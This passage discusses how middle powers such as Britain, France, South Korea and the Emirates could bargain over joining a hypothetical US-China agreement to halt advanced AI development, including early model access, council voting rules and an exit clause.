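If the United States and China stopped advancing their AI, other states could catch up more easily. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the next closest developer could do so in a couple of years unless the halt applied everywhere. Suppose staying out of an agreement is worth 3 to France while the leaders keep racing, because it can't catch them, but 8 if they stop. If membership is worth 6, France would join without payment before the halt but would need an inducement of at least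 2 once it begins.

These second-tier states have different things to bargain with. Britain has a government institute that tests advanced models. France has the developer Mistral. South Korean companies make most of the specialized memory that advanced AI chips need, so South Korea could slow down either superpower. The Emirates have money and electricity but depend on American chips for their planned campus in Abu Dhabi. The United States can therefore put far more pressure on the Emirates than on South Korea.

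All four might want access to new models before the public gets them. Supervised online access would help governments find the models' dangerous abilities and repair weaknesses in their own computer systems before attackers could exploit them, though an intelligence agency could also use it to plan attacks. If an agreement halted the development of more powerful models, there would be few new ones to see early, and the agency would have to offer something else, such as computing power for permitted uses or a share in a joint laboratory.

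A vote would be worth more to rival AI powers because the agreement would restrict their own developers. The draft superintelligence agreement allows its two-member council to add states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The institute wants to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. One compromise would be to add seats for five second-tier states and require approval from both superpowers and at least two of the five. None of the five could then block a decision alone or hold out for a private payment, but any four together could stop a deal that served only the superpowers.

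Bringing these states in would also make the agreement between the superpowers more secure. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members would sign, a group that includes Britain and France but not South Korea or the Emirates. He recommends the four-month exit clause largely because an outsider might build advanced AI, and would not recommend it otherwise. If South Korea and the Emirates joined, the United States and China would have less reason to insist on a quick exit.
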